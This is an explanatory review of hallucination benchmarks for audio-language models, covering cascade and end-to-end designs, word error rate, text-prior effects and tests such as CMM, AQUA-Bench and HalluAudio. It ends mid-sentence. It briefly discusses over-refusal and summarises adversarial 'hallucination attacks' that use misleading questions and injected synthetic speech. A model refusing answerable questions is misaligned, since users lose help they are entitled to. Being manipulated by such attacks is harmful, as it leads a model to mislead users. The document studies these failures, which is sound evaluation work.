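# Hallucination benchmarks for audio-language models and the assumption of reliable transcription

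## What audio-language models do with speech

An audio-language model is a language model that takes both sound and text as input and answers in text or speech. A user can play it a voicemail and ask who called, play it a street recording and ask what is making the noise, or talk to it. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (Yang, Ho and Lee, 2025) lists speech, other sounds and music among the inputs. Some developers train such a model from scratch, while others add audio input to an existing text model. Papers also call these models large audio-language models (LALMs) or speech LLMs.

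Audio-language models sometimes report things that the recording does not support, such as a barking dog in a clip of an empty room or a reason that a caller never gave. Researchers call these errors hallucinations and count them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of recordings and questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as any information that a model presents as fact without support from the recording or, where a question goes beyond the recording, from outside facts.

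A model that answers questions about speech has to get the words right. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), who built the speech-recognition benchmark WildASR, object in *Back to Basics* that audio benchmarks often assume that it does. This raises the question of what hallucination benchmarks for audio-language models measure, and whether a model's score would show that it had misheard the words.

### With a transcript in the middle

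In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) used synthetic voices to convert a question from CommonsenseQA, a written test of everyday knowledge, to speech and put it to systems of two designs. The question was in which city you might find a mountie at a subway stop, with five choices that included Toronto and New York City. The answer is Toronto, because a mountie is a Canadian police officer.

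The older design is the cascade. Speech recognition (ASR) software turns speech into a written transcript, a text-only language model works out an answer from the transcript, and a third program can read that answer aloud. The language model never receives the sound. In Billa's test, the recogniser was Whisper-large-v3, a widely used OpenAI model, which transcribed "mountie" as "Amante". This removed the only Canadian clue, and the language model chose New York City, a reasonable guess about somebody at a subway stop.

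When the recogniser in a cascade loses words, every later stage has to work without them. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists this spread of errors as a weakness of early cascades, along with the loss of non-verbal cues. A transcript normally leaves out the speaker's identity, their mood, and what is happening in the background, so a sarcastic "great" and a sincere one are transcribed identically.

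In exchange, a cascade produces text that developers can inspect. In the log of the mountie question, they would find "Amante" and see at once what went wrong. Kim (2026), in *Introducing Eleven Realtime*, presents this as a selling point of new voice agents from the company ElevenLabs, since text at every step lets a developer "tell a misheard word from a wrong decision". The argument is sound, although ElevenLabs sells cascades and so has an interest in praising them. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* also recommends a chain of separate components to those who want to inspect or change the text between stages.

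### Without one

An end-to-end model answers directly from the sound, without a transcript in between. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin et al., 2025) describes three typical parts: an audio encoder, an adapter and a language model.

The encoder is a neural network that turns sound into lists of numbers. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes how this works in one recent model. The software first converts the recording to 16,000 samples per second. Every 10 milliseconds, it measures the energy in 128 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window. This produces a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with one column for each measurement. The encoder condenses the columns sixteenfold, so each list covers about 160 milliseconds of sound. A three-second question becomes about 19 lists, of which a half-second word takes up about three.

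A language model represents each piece of text, called a token, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The adapter converts the encoder's output into lists of the same kind so that the language model can use it. Many adapters are linear projectors, which multiply every list by one learned matrix. Others are Q-Formers, small networks that extract a set of summary lists from a stretch of sound. Some developers instead convert the sound into discrete units from a fixed inventory. According to Wang and colleagues, discrete units fit a language model more easily, but continuous numbers keep more acoustic detail.

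The language model then processes the converted sound together with any written text and generates the answer. *Audio Flamingo 3* (2025) describes an open example, in which a projector joins an audio encoder to Qwen-2.5-7B, a text model with seven billion parameters. Its developers started from the encoder of Whisper large-v3, the recogniser that Billa used in the cascades. The Qwen team trained its encoder on 40 million hours of audio paired with text that a recogniser had generated. An end-to-end model may well have learned to behave like a recogniser even though it has no separate one.

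Any of the three parts can lose words. The encoder may blur two similar sounds, or the adapter may place a rare word too close to a common one. The language model is also strongly biased toward what people usually say. Tay and colleagues warn that when a recording breaks off mid-sentence, a model may complete it with words that nobody spoke. Such errors matter a good deal in software that acts on commands, where adding "all" to "delete" changes what is deleted.

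Ultravox, an end-to-end model in Billa's test, also answered "New York City" to the mountie question. Billa attributes both wrong answers to the same mishearing. A reader can check this in the cascade's transcript, but Ultravox produced no intermediate transcript.

A transcript gives only partial evidence of what an audio-language model heard. OpenAI's interface for live speech can supply one alongside the conversation, but a separate recogniser writes it, and OpenAI tells developers to treat it as guidance "rather than precisely what the model heard". OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) describes a case in which the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident" while the end-to-end model replied, correctly, about an auto accident. A critic who trusted that transcript would blame the model for the recogniser's mistake. Developers can ask the end-to-end model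 itself to transcribe, but this requires a second run with different instructions, so the transcript may not match what the model heard when it produced the answer.

Billa also looked for a transcript inside the models by translating their internal numbers into the nearest words at successive layers. At the last layer of Ultravox, 34% of the resulting tokens also appeared in the reference transcript, the text that a dataset treats as what was said. Where one reference had "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the recovered text had "the House of Commons in July". Billa then gave the recovered text to a second copy of Ultravox's language model. The copy sorted news stories by topic with 88.1% accuracy, slightly better than Ultravox, but scored 33.1% on the commonsense questions, against Ultravox's 66.9%. Ultravox does seem to need something like text. When Billa erased the text-related part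 of its internal numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero on every task, while erasing a random part of the same size lowered accuracy on news topics by four points. But the text a researcher can recover is too garbled to serve as a record of what the model heard.

Current products do not always fit one design. Kim calls the ElevenLabs agents "Speech to Speech models" because they take in and produce sound, although they are cascades internally. GPT-Live-1, which became available to developers in September 2026, listens and speaks at the same time. It can also delegate deeper reasoning to other models, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. If it mishears a name, it can pass the error on to those models, much as a cascade would.

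### Counting wrong words

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER). Software lines the transcript up with the reference and counts the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} \times 100\%$$

*S* is the number of substituted words, *D* the number of deleted words, *I* the number of inserted words, and *N* the number of words in the reference transcript. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, Tay and colleagues count characters instead, which gives the character error rate (CER).

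If a speaker says "stop" and the recogniser writes "stop the car now", the transcript has three insertions and no substitutions or deletions. Dividing by the one word spoken gives a word error rate of (0 + 0 + 3) / 1, or 300%. The rate has no upper limit because a recogniser can insert any number of words. Tay and colleagues measured a character error rate of 224.4% for the 2024 model Qwen2-Audio on Japanese recordings that broke off early.

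If the speaker says "no I can" and the transcript reads "no I can't", one of three words has changed, so the error rate is (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, about 33%. Tay and colleagues, who give this example, describe the error as a single insertion, presumably of the negation, but counted in whole words it is a substitution. The change reverses the meaning, whereas the transcript with the 300% error rate still conveys the instruction to stop.

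The WER formula gives every word the same weight and does not account for the cause of an error. Frieske and Shi (2024) contrast two kinds of failure in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*. In the first, "millimeter" became "miller made her", which sounds similar. In the second, the speaker said "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now", and the recogniser produced several lines about someone called Annabel. Fluent text that nobody spoke is a transcription hallucination. Because WER counts its words in the same way as sound-alikes, researchers have devised separate measures for invented text.

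Averaging also hides important errors. Researchers commonly divide the total errors in a dataset by its total number of reference words, so getting a one-word command wrong barely changes the result, even if that was the only word that mattered.

### Four things that can go wrong

A system can have a low WER and still give a bad answer. Of the four replies to the mountie recording below, the first came from Billa's cascade and the other three are hypothetical.

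| Outcome | Word the model worked from | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | "Amante" | New York City |
| Error of reasoning | "mountie" | New York City |
| Invented statement | "mountie" | Toronto, because the speaker mentions a parade there |
| Refusal | "mountie" | The recording does not give enough information to name a city |

The first two replies are both "New York City", so an examiner who sees only the reply cannot tell whether the model failed to recognize the word "mounties" or recognized it but failed to connect it with Canada. The model needs better speech recognition in the first case and better reasoning in the second.

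Billa's comparison gives some idea of how many errors come from mishearing and how many from reasoning. It paired each end-to-end model whose language model was publicly available with a cascade that used the same language model, so that a difference in reasoning ability could not be mistaken for a difference in hearing. When Ultravox and its paired cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and in 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct. This suggests that most of the shared errors came from reasoning, although Ultravox writes no transcript, so the conclusion that it heard correctly is partly an inference. When the task was to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, 66% of the shared errors came with a faulty transcript, as one would expect when losing a single "not" can reverse the answer. Both tests used clean synthetic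 speech, so neither figure is a reliable guide to performance on a noisy phone call.

The third reply names the right city but is still a hallucination, because nobody in the recording mentioned a parade. It would get full marks on a multiple-choice test. Soi and colleagues criticise such scoring because it can miss unsupported details in an otherwise correct response.

Mishearing and invention also overlap. If the cascade had written "Amante is probably in New York City", it would have attributed to the speaker a name the speaker never used, which is a hallucination by the definition above. But the name came from the recogniser, and the language model added nothing to the question it received. A recogniser can also make up a whole sentence, which the language model then reports faithfully. "Hallucination" describes the final statement, which can originate in either stage.

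Whether the refusal is a mistake depends on the sound. In a clear recording, the word "mountie" is audible and answers the question, so declining to answer is an over-refusal. If a passing train had drowned out the word, the same reply would be the best one available. Soi and colleagues classify an honest admission of uncertainty as grounded, so it does not count as a hallucination. Under that rule, a model could avoid every hallucination by refusing every question, so a low hallucination rate means little without the refusal rate.

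## Audio-understanding benchmarks and how much sound they need

Developers often judge audio-language models by general audio-understanding benchmarks, which measure accuracy but don't count hallucinations separately. A high score suggests fewer hallucinations only if the model needs the recording to answer the questions. In that case, the score reflects how accurately the model interprets audio, and a model that does this well should hallucinate less.

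### What the benchmarks contain

*AIR-Bench* (2024) covers speech, music, other sounds and mixtures of them. In one recording, a person talks about the start-up costs of a restaurant while another says "yeah yeah", and the question is whether the listener agrees. Most questions in the benchmark are multiple-choice. About 2,000 are open-ended, and GPT-4 grades the answers.

*MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) is meant to test expert knowledge and reasoning. It pairs 10,000 clips, about ten seconds long on average, with multiple-choice questions that experts wrote and GPT-4 supplemented with more options. Researchers often run only test-mini, a 1,000-question sample. *MMAR* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses clips of about 20 seconds from internet videos, where speech, music and other sounds often overlap. *MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025) adds recordings of up to ten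 minutes, questions about several recordings at once, and questions with up to ten options.

These benchmarks usually give the model a recording and a written question about it, but in *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) the question itself is spoken. The benchmark contains 6,783 spoken instructions, such as "What's the placebo phenomenon?", which a model has to answer from its own knowledge. People recorded about a quarter of them, and the rest are synthesised speech.

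*AHELM* (2025) combines 14 existing datasets, including parts of AIR-Bench, with two new ones. It ranks models on ten aspects, from reasoning to safety, and some of its tasks are plain transcription.

| Benchmark | Questions | Format | Share about speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | About 21,000 | 19,000 single-choice, 2,000 free answers | One of four sound categories |
| MMAU | 10,000 | Multiple choice | About a third |
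| MMAR | 1,000 | Multiple choice | 29% speech alone, more in mixtures |
| MMAU-Pro | 5,305 | 4,593 multiple-choice, 625 free answers, 87 tests of following instructions | 17% speech alone, more in mixtures and spoken questions |
| VoiceBench | 6,783 | About half multiple choice, the rest free answers | All |
| AHELM | 39,538 | Choices, free answers and transcripts | Most of the datasets |

These tests are still in use. *AudioRSI* (October 2026), a paper on training models to improve their own audio reasoning, reports results on MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro.

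### Asking the questions without the recording

One MMAU question asks the model to identify the source of "the moo sound". Anybody who can read will choose the cow.

In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (April 2026), Foo, Yang and colleagues measured how common such questions are. They tested eight audio-language models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on MMAU's test-mini, MMAR and MMAU-Pro. Each model answered the questions with the full recording, with only a fragment of it, and with no recording. Earlier researchers had replaced the recording with noise or silence, but Foo and colleagues left it out because silence can itself disturb a model's answers.

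Foo and colleagues also changed the scoring. The standard software for MMAU and MMAR searches a model's reply for the text of the right option, which penalises correct but wordy replies. On 185 replies where the format mattered, this method agreed with human graders 26.0% of the time, compared with 97.2% for a judge model. They therefore used a judge model wherever simple software could not find the chosen option.

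The text prior is the part of a score that a model can earn from the written question alone. Foo and colleagues summarise it with a ratio:

$$\text{text-prior rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy without audio}}{\text{accuracy with audio}}$$

Audio Flamingo 3 answered 75.0% of the MMAU questions correctly with the recordings and 60.9% without them. Its text-prior rate, which is the accuracy without audio divided by the accuracy with it, was 81%. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was 65.1% on MMAU, 60.5% on MMAR and 72.1% on MMAU-Pro.

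These rates somewhat overstate the problem. A model that picks at random among four options gets 25% right, and the ratio counts those lucky guesses as answers inferred from the text. DeSTA-2.5, built on Llama 3.1, scored 28.1% on MMAU without audio, which is barely better than guessing, yet its text-prior rate is 43%. The last column below corrects for this by subtracting the chance score from both accuracies before dividing. Foo and colleagues do not make this correction, but it can be calculated from their figures.

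| Model and benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Text-prior rate | Rate above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75.0% | 60.9% | 81.2% | 72% |
| DeSTA-2.5, MMAU | 65.2% | 28.1% | 43.1% | 8% |
| Eight-model average, MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 65.1% | 45% |
| Eight-model average, MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 60.5% | 29% |
| Eight-model average, MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 72.1% | 42% |

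The MMAR figure may still be too high. Foo and colleagues assume a chance score of 25%, but some MMAR questions have only two or three options, and Ma and colleagues put the chance score at 29.3%. Using that score lowers the corrected rate to 18%. MMAU has a more serious problem, since the average model keeps almost half of its above-chance score without the audio.

Training on audio can also make a model better at answering questions without audio. Qwen2.5-7B, the text model inside Audio Flamingo 3, scored 45.5% on MMAU from the questions alone. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 15 points higher, also without the recordings. Perhaps Audio Flamingo 3 learned during training which answers such questions usually have.

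Kumar and colleagues, who developed MMAU-Pro, had judged the benchmark more favourably. When they replaced the recordings with noise, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fell from 52.2% to 30.6%, and they inferred that the questions contained few usable hints. But Audio Flamingo 3 fell only from 51.7% to 47.2% in the same test, which is hard to reconcile with that inference. They also tested text-only models on the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.3%, well below the 23.4% expected from random guessing. A score that far below chance suggests a problem with the format or the scoring, and Foo and colleagues got 31.2% from the same model on the multiple-choice part.

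Another experiment by Kumar and colleagues supports the critics. They had GPT-4o reword the questions but kept the recordings the same, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B improved from 43.4% to 48.6%, apparently because the new wording helped the model choose an answer.

Benchmark developers could run such a test on each question and delete those that fail. According to *AuDiR* (Wei, Ma and Chen, 2026), the MMAU, MMAR and STAR-Bench (discussed below) developers reported how models did without the original audio but did not use the results to remove questions. It seems possible to write questions whose wording reveals little about the answer. On AuDiR's own 201 questions, which concern matters such as the speed of a passing car, Gemini-3.8-flash scored 23.9% without audio, about what guessing would produce.

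### How much of the recording a model needs

Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into two, three, four or five equal pieces and gave the models each piece separately. They first picked out the questions that a model answered correctly with the full recording and wrongly without it. Averaged over the models, these made up 29.1% of MMAU, 30.4% of MMAR and 22.2% of MMAU-Pro. The model answered wrongly on every piece for only 3.0–4.2% of these questions, so only about 1% of each benchmark's questions seemed to need the entire recording.

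The true share is probably higher, because a question counted as answerable from a fragment if the model got it right on any one fragment. A model that guessed independently on five fragments, with four options each time, would get at least one right with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Real models tend to repeat the same wrong answer to a question, so their guesses are not independent, but some of the successes must be luck.

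A question can depend completely on correct hearing even if a fragment of the recording is enough to answer it, so needing only a fragment is not a flaw. In Billa's mountie recording, a fragment containing the word "mountie" would be enough, and no other fragment would help.

Speech questions depend on the recording more than most. Without it, average accuracy on them fell by 27.7 percentage points on MMAU, 27.0 on MMAR and 24.7 on MMAU-Pro. Accuracy fell by 18.8 points on MMAU's music questions and only 2.9 on MMAU-Pro's questions about other sounds, although the drop on MMAU's sound questions, 25.6 points, was close to that for speech. Playing only half the clip lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points on speech questions and by less than 5 on music and sound questions, probably because a guitar is still recognisable from half a solo, but half a sentence often leaves out the part that the question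 is about.

So the text prior is a weaker objection to speech questions than to the benchmarks as a whole. It still applies, because the models got 33–40% of speech questions right without any speech as input.

### Replacing the sound with words

A model may need the recording, but only for its words. *STAR-Bench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write a detailed description of each recording and then answer the questions from the description alone. Its accuracy fell by only 5.9% on MMAU's test-mini and 9.0% on MMAR.

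This result means that text can carry nearly all the information needed to answer the questions. The model still needed the sound, because it had to listen in order to write the description. Gemini's instructions were to describe speech as well as music and background noise, so its description of someone talking could include much of what a transcript would.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues wrote questions about things that are hard to put into words. In one task, the model hears three shuffled pieces of a sound, such as water filling a container, and has to restore their order. In another, it has to work out where sounds come from. Using descriptions lowered Gemini's accuracy by 31.5% on the ordering questions and 35.2% on the spatial ones. However, the ordering task excluded recordings that were mainly speech. The contrast shows that descriptions can't fully replace the sound in some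 listening tasks, but it gives little evidence about whether this could also be true of questions about speech.

AHELM tests transcripts instead of descriptions, comparing 14 audio-language models with three cascades built on GPT-4o. In the second version of the paper, the cascade with GPT-4o-mini Transcribe ranked 6th of the 17 systems overall, ahead of nine audio-language models.

*AHELM* attributes the result partly to the recognisers, which transcribed better than most of the audio-language models and coped better with noise. It adds that text is a good substitute for the sound in most of the tasks. Several of the tasks also score transcription itself, which favours a system with a dedicated recogniser. The ranking is based on win rates, meaning how often a system beats a randomly chosen rival, so sixth place does not show how large the differences were.

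How much sound a benchmark needs depends on the task, as two of AHELM's datasets show. In MELD, the model has to name the speaker's emotion in lines from the television series *Friends*. The cascades did best on it, although their transcripts contained no tone of voice, so the words alone must often have revealed the emotion. The same cascades finished in the lower half on MUStARD, which tests for sarcasm and so depends more on tone.

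VoiceBench is an extreme case because the spoken instruction contains everything the model needs to know. The question is in the audio, so a model cannot guess the answer from written text alone, as it can on MMAU. However, a transcript of the words is enough to answer it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a cascade of Whisper-large-v3 and GPT-4o scored 87.2 out of 100, slightly above the 86.1 of the end-to-end GPT-4o-Audio. GPT-4o scored 89.8 when it received the instructions in writing, so using speech lowered the cascade's score by about 2.5 points. The end-to-end model VITA dropped much further, from 74.5 on written instructions to 36.3 on spoken ones.

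Results on other speech questions conflict over whether models do better with transcripts or audio. On the main MMAU test, GPT-4o with transcripts from a small Whisper model answered 68.3% of the speech questions correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the audio, got 55.9%. On MMAU's test-mini set, the two scored almost the same. On MMAU-Pro's speech questions, GPT-4o with transcripts from the larger Whisper-large-v3 scored 38.4%, against 68.2% for GPT-4o Audio.

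One explanation is that MMAU-Pro requires more than words, for instance to follow who is speaking when. But the same cascade also did badly on the benchmark's spoken questions, scoring 38.6% against 57.5%. About two thirds of those questions test science or general knowledge, where an accurate transcript ought to be enough, so some of the gap probably comes from how Kumar and colleagues set up the cascade.

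### What a score can reveal about hallucination

Comparing a model's scores with and without audio provides useful evidence. If its accuracy on speech questions rises from 40% to 67% when it is given the recordings, as the eight-model average did on MMAU, it must be getting a lot of information from them. A model that gains nothing either doesn't use the audio or can't interpret it, so there is little reason to trust its account of a recording. An accuracy score alone cannot distinguish the two models.

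Even with the comparison, multiple-choice accuracy does not give a hallucination rate, because a model can choose the right answer despite having invented a detail, such as the parade in the mountie example. Sakshi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that MMAU leaves out open-ended answers, in which models can make errors such as hallucinations.

A wrong choice is just as ambiguous, as the mountie question showed. Sakshi and colleagues had people sort the errors in 500 answers from each of two 2024 models. They attributed 55% of Qwen2-Audio-Instruct's errors and 64% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's to perception. That category presumably includes both misheard words and hallucinated sounds.

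Most of the multiple-choice questions also give a model no credit for answering "I don't know". MMAU instructs the model to choose one option, so guessing is always better than abstaining. MMAU-Pro's scoring software selects the option closest in meaning to the model's reply. If a model replied that the recording was too noisy to tell, the software would still assign it one of the options and sometimes mark it correct.

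AHELM contains a few exceptions. In PARADE, one of its two new datasets, a voice says a sentence such as "I need to backspace that error", and the model must decide whether the speaker is more likely to be a programmer or a typist, or answer "unclear". CoRe-Bench, the other new dataset, includes questions that the recorded conversation cannot answer. These come closer to a hallucination test, because a model can fail by claiming to know something that the recording does not contain. VoiceBench also rewards refusals, but only for 520 harmful requests, and it detects refusals by stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a model could pass without understanding the request.

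Free-answer questions give a model room to invent things, but models can score just as well on them without the recordings. MMAU-Pro has 625 such questions, and a judge model marks each reply against a reference answer for qualities such as correctness and completeness. In tests by Foo and colleagues, eight models averaged 66.0% on these questions with the recordings and 67.9% without them. They suggest that audio can distract a model when the question already hints strongly at the answer. The judge may also have scored plausible replies too highly.

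## Hallucination tests with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions

The simplest hallucination test asks about something that is not in the recording, whereas accuracy tests mostly ask about things that are. For example, a researcher plays a model a recording of rain, asks "Is there a dog barking in the audio?", and counts a "yes" as a hallucination. Simple software can score the replies, so the test needs no judge model. The answer key is reliable as long as the researcher knows everything in the recording.

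### Asking about absent sounds

The method comes from research on models that describe images. In 2024, a group at National Taiwan University was among the first to use it on audio-language models. The group found that the models described recordings well but were worse at answering yes-or-no questions about them.

Kuan and Lee (2024), in *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?*, followed this up by testing models on pairs of recordings. They mixed short sounds, such as a cough or a meowing cat, into a background recording, and made a second version that lacked one of the sounds. They asked the same question about both, for instance whether a cat was meowing. The right answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other, so a model that ignores the recording and gives the same answer both times cannot get both right.

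Qwen2-Audio-Instruct answered "yes" to 92.2% of these questions and got both versions right in only 3.8% of pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "yes" to only 4.0% of the questions and got both versions right in 2.2% of pairs. When Kuan and Lee had Qwen2-Audio-Instruct describe the recording before answering, it got 25.2% of pairs right, which suggests that it had detected more of the sound than its first answers showed. When they replaced the recordings with silence, the models still reported sounds, such as "a car door closing nearby".

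In *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024) asked about absent sounds that a model would be likely to report. Models learn from captioned recordings in which some sounds are over-represented. If the captions often mention barking, a model may report barking when the dog in the recording only whimpers. Their benchmark, CMM, also covers video. Its sound-only part has 200 recordings, each with one question about a sound that is present and one about a sound that is absent. The absent sounds are either very common in a large set of captions or often mentioned together with whatever is making the noise.

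CMM gives each model two scores. Perception accuracy is how often it answers "yes" when a sound is present, and hallucination resistance is how often it answers "no" when a sound is absent. If a model says "yes" with the same probability *y* whatever it hears, its perception accuracy is *y* and its hallucination resistance is 1 − *y*, so the two add up to 100%. The excess over 100% indicates how much the answers depend on the recording. The last column below gives this excess, calculated from Leng and colleagues' published scores.

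| Model (all 2024 or earlier) | "Yes" to present sounds | "No" to absent sounds | Excess over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingGPT | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Reka-core | 25.0% | 76.0% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.0% | 14.5% | 8.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.5% | 34.5% | 33.0 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 77.5% | 94.0% | 71.5 |

GroundingGPT answered "yes" every time. Reka-core mostly answered "no", and its answers depended on the recordings barely more than GroundingGPT's did. Qwen2-Audio was much better than Reka-core at telling present sounds from absent ones, although Reka-core would seem far more reliable if judged only by hallucination resistance.

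Scores on CMM have risen since. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.1 for a version of Audex, an audio-language model from Nvidia. Readers cannot tell from this single figure whether the remaining errors were false "yes" or false "no" answers.

Newer models still fail when the questions are designed to mislead them. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* reports attack success rates of 95.35% against Audio Flamingo 3 and 79.65% against Gemini 3 Pro. Because the attacks are deliberate, these rates are weak evidence of how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. Some attacks word the question to encourage a false answer. Others add synthesised speech describing events that are absent from the recording. A model could transcribe the added speech perfectly and still fail by reporting the described event as a sound it heard.

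In *AHa-Bench*, Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) sort hallucinations by source into semantic, acoustic, and semantic-acoustic confusion. Judging by the names, if somebody in a quiet room talks about a dog, a semantic hallucination would misreport what the person said, an acoustic one would add a noise such as a slamming door, and a semantic-acoustic one would report barking because the speaker mentioned a dog. Cheng and colleagues tested seven open models, which had particular trouble understanding meaning and sound together.

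Misheard and invented words would presumably both fall into the semantic class, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which of the two occurred.

### Questions without a right answer

A multiple-choice test can have a similar effect if the right option is removed. *AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) does this with questions about animals, musical instruments and human noises such as coughs, and with questions from MMAU. For a recording of a barking dog, it might offer cat, bird, lion and frog. Other versions offer options of the wrong kind, such as moods for a question about a violin, or ask about something that can't be determined from sound, such as the dog's colour. The right choice is then "None of the above" or "Unanswerable".

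A model that cannot recognise barking might fail such a question for the wrong reason. AQUA-Bench therefore uses conditional accuracy, which counts only the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form:

$$\text{conditional accuracy} = \frac{\text{original answered correctly and altered version rejected}}{\text{original answered correctly}}$$

Audio Flamingo 3 identified 77.5% of the animals. When the right animal was missing from the options, it chose "None of the above" in only 0.7% of the cases that counted. Qwen2.5-Omni identified 96.4% of the animals. It evidently could reject a list of options, since it rejected 83.6% of the lists with options of the wrong kind, but it rejected only 20.5% of the lists that merely lacked the right animal.

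Conditional accuracy can be misleading for a weak model. LTU, an older model, identified only 5.0% of the animals, so its 61.1% conditional accuracy on lists without the right animal is based on very few questions.

Scores also depend heavily on the instructions. Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose from 20.5% to 59.1% when the prompt told it to reason first about whether the question was answerable. Every model improved when the prompt explicitly allowed "None of the above". AQUA-Bench therefore partly measures whether a model assumes that one of the listed animals must be right.

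This makes it doubtful that a wrong choice is a hallucination in the usual sense. A model that picks "cat" from a list without "dog" might never have mentioned a cat if it had answered in its own words. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, point out that the format prevents the model from freely inventing an answer, and that the "none" option gives it a hint. They also write that AQUA-Bench contains no speech. This is true of its recordings of animals, instruments and coughs, but the part taken from MMAU presumably contains some.

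### How HalluAudio works

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HalluAudio*, released a larger benchmark in April 2026, with 5,720 questions about speech, other sounds and music. (The counts in its list of tasks add up to 5,917, so one of the figures is out of date or mistaken.)

Zhao and colleagues started from public collections of labeled clips. The speech comes from Common Voice, a collection of short recorded sentences with transcripts. Software then used the labels to fill in question templates, such as "Does the word '[AAA]' appear before the word '[BBB]' in the recording?" It changed the wording or the recording as little as possible to make a question with a different answer. This contrasting group has 2,662 questions. Another 621 are about something absent from the recording, such as what a woman says in a recording of a man.

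Two annotators and a senior reviewer checked in three rounds that the questions suited their recordings, had correct answers, and could provoke the intended hallucinations. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They revised or dropped 4–5% of the questions because of disagreements. It is unclear whether they reviewed every question, as the main text says, or only selected subsets, as the appendix says.

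Templates can produce stilted questions, so Zhao and colleagues rewrote 1,000 of them by hand and tested five models on both versions. Accuracy changed by 0.7 percentage points on average, which suggests that the exact wording has little effect.

The speech part has ten tasks. The table gives the accuracy of three of the eleven models tested on it.

| Speech task | Questions | MiMo-Audio | Step-Audio-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
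|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the two voices overlap? | 189 | 96.30% | 99.47% | 9.84% |
| Does one word come before another? | 245 | 79.59% | 61.22% | 38.59% |
| Does a word occur a given number of times? | 156 | 55.13% | 51.92% | 35.76% |
| How many times does a word occur? | 178 | 57.87% | 48.31% | 2.26% |
| Which instance of a word was faster? | 230 | 24.78% | 50.00% | 1.74% |
| Which instance of a word was louder? | 225 | 47.56% | 50.22% | 0.00% |
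| What does the speaker say? (nobody speaks) | 192 | 2.62% | 1.56% | 2.14% |
| What does the man or woman say? (no such speaker) | 172 | 0.58% | 3.49% | 7.56% |
| Does the recording match this text? (swapped words) | 310 | 91.22% | 14.15% | 56.57% |
| Does the recording match this text? (deleted words) | 303 | 72.73% | 2.53% | 11.51% |
| Average of the ten tasks | 2,200 | 52.84% | 38.29% | 16.60% |

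MiMo-Audio, from Xiaomi, had the highest average and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest.

Questions about recordings without speech come closest to the ordinary meaning of hallucination, because the model can't have misheard one word as another. In one published example, the recording contains only white noise, and the question is what the speaker says. Phi-4-Multimodal answered "and subscribe for more videos!", while GPT-4o-Audio produced a passage about the cost of higher education.

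The scoring of this task is puzzling, however. Pengi, an older Microsoft model, answered "static", which seems fair, but Zhao and colleagues list the reply as an error. They mark Step-Audio-2's answer, "There is white noise", as correct, yet the model scored 1.56% on the task. Llama-Omni2 scored 99.93%, although in the example it answered that it had no access to the recording. Perhaps the scoring software accepted such replies as correct here. The scores are hard to interpret without the full set of replies.

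### Why accuracy is a poor measure

According to its abstract, HalluAudio measures a hallucination rate, but its list of metrics contains no formula for one. Its main results are accuracy scores, which can fall for reasons that have little to do with a model inventing content.

Suppose a test has 100 questions about sounds that are present and 100 about sounds that are absent. Four models that answer without using the audio would score as follows.

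| Model | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers | False "yes" to absent sounds | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always says "no" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy ranks a model that always answers "yes" above one that always refuses to answer, even though the first reports every absent sound it is asked about and the second reports none. Accuracy also does not distinguish a model that always answers "yes" from one that always answers "no", although only the first reports sounds that are not there.

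The balance of right answers matters too. If *p* is the share of questions to which the right answer is "yes", then a model that answers every question has

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times (\text{share of present sounds accepted}) + (1 - p) \times (\text{share of absent sounds rejected})$$

A model that always answers "yes" scores *p*, the share of questions where the sound is present. It would get 80% on a test where 80% of the sounds were present, and 20% on a test where 20% were present.

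Zhao and colleagues recognise that accuracy is not enough and add further measures. The most useful are the yes ratio, which is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of yes-or-no questions, and the false refusal rate:

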